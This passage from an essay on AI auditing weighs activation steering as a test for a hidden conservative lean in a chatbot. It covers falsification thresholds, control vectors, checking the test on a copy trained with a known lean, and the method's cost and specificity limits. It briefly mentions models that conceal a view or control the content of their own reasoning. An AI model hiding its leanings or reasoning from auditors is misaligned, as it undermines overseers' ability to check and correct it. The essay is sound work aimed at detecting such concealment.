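This form of the claim fails if the test detects the lean in the specially trained copy but the original's share stays below 60 per cent at every layer and dose that worked on the copy. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval should be under 60 per cent, which would take about 100 independent answers if the true share were 50 per cent. Answers on the same issue aren't independent, so the auditor needs to test many issues, not just many wordings.

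Some results would leave the claim unsupported without refuting it. Random vectors or the bluntness vector might shift the answers just as far to the right, or the model might agree with both a statement and its opposite. If the test misses the lean in the trained copy, the auditor can't use it to draw conclusions about the chatbot.

A critic could always reply that the lean is too well hidden for this vector to detect. That reply is fair the first time, if the critic can name another test that would reveal the lean. Without such a test, the claim that the model has a hidden lean predicts nothing.

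A positive result would also have limits. If the original took the conservative side in 75 per cent of answers and the controls didn't, the auditor could say that weakening this model's neutrality brings out conservative answers. The auditor would need the earlier version of the model to tell whether a developer introduced this tendency.

### Is steering worth the trouble?

The best argument for steering is that it gives causal evidence. A probe's reading or an English description of an activation may only reflect a conservative article the model is processing. If changing the activation changes the answers, and suitable control changes don't, the auditor knows that the altered computation affects what the model writes.

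Steering also relies less on a model's self-reports. This matters more as models get better at controlling the content of their own reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models at this that Anthropic has tested. But an auditor still has to read the steered model's answers, so the problems with questionnaires and judges remain. In the study by Luo and colleagues, agreement between an automatic judge and three human raters fell below the standard the researchers had set.

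Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to audit most leading commercial models without the developer's help. Bućan and colleagues could test seven of these models because they used prompts, which don't require that access. Searching for suitable layers and steering strengths is also slow. A full search for one trait took Zeng and colleagues about 10 hours for Qwen and 13 for gpt-oss on one high-end processor.

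Specificity is the more basic problem, because an auditor needs more of it than a developer does. A developer may not mind if a vector for warmth also makes a chatbot chattier, but an auditor who can't tell a conservative lean from bluntness, or from a tendency to agree, can't conclude that the model leans conservative. The vectors tested so far have often failed to separate such traits, and most of the tests used models far smaller than the leading ones.

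For most chatbots, steering adds little to answering the first two audit questions. The public sees the model's default behavior and can change it only through prompts, so auditors can measure that behavior more directly and with less effort by varying their questions and prompts. Steering is worth the effort mainly when someone with access to the weights has a specific reason to suspect that a model is suppressing a view, and can check the test on a copy trained to have a known lean.
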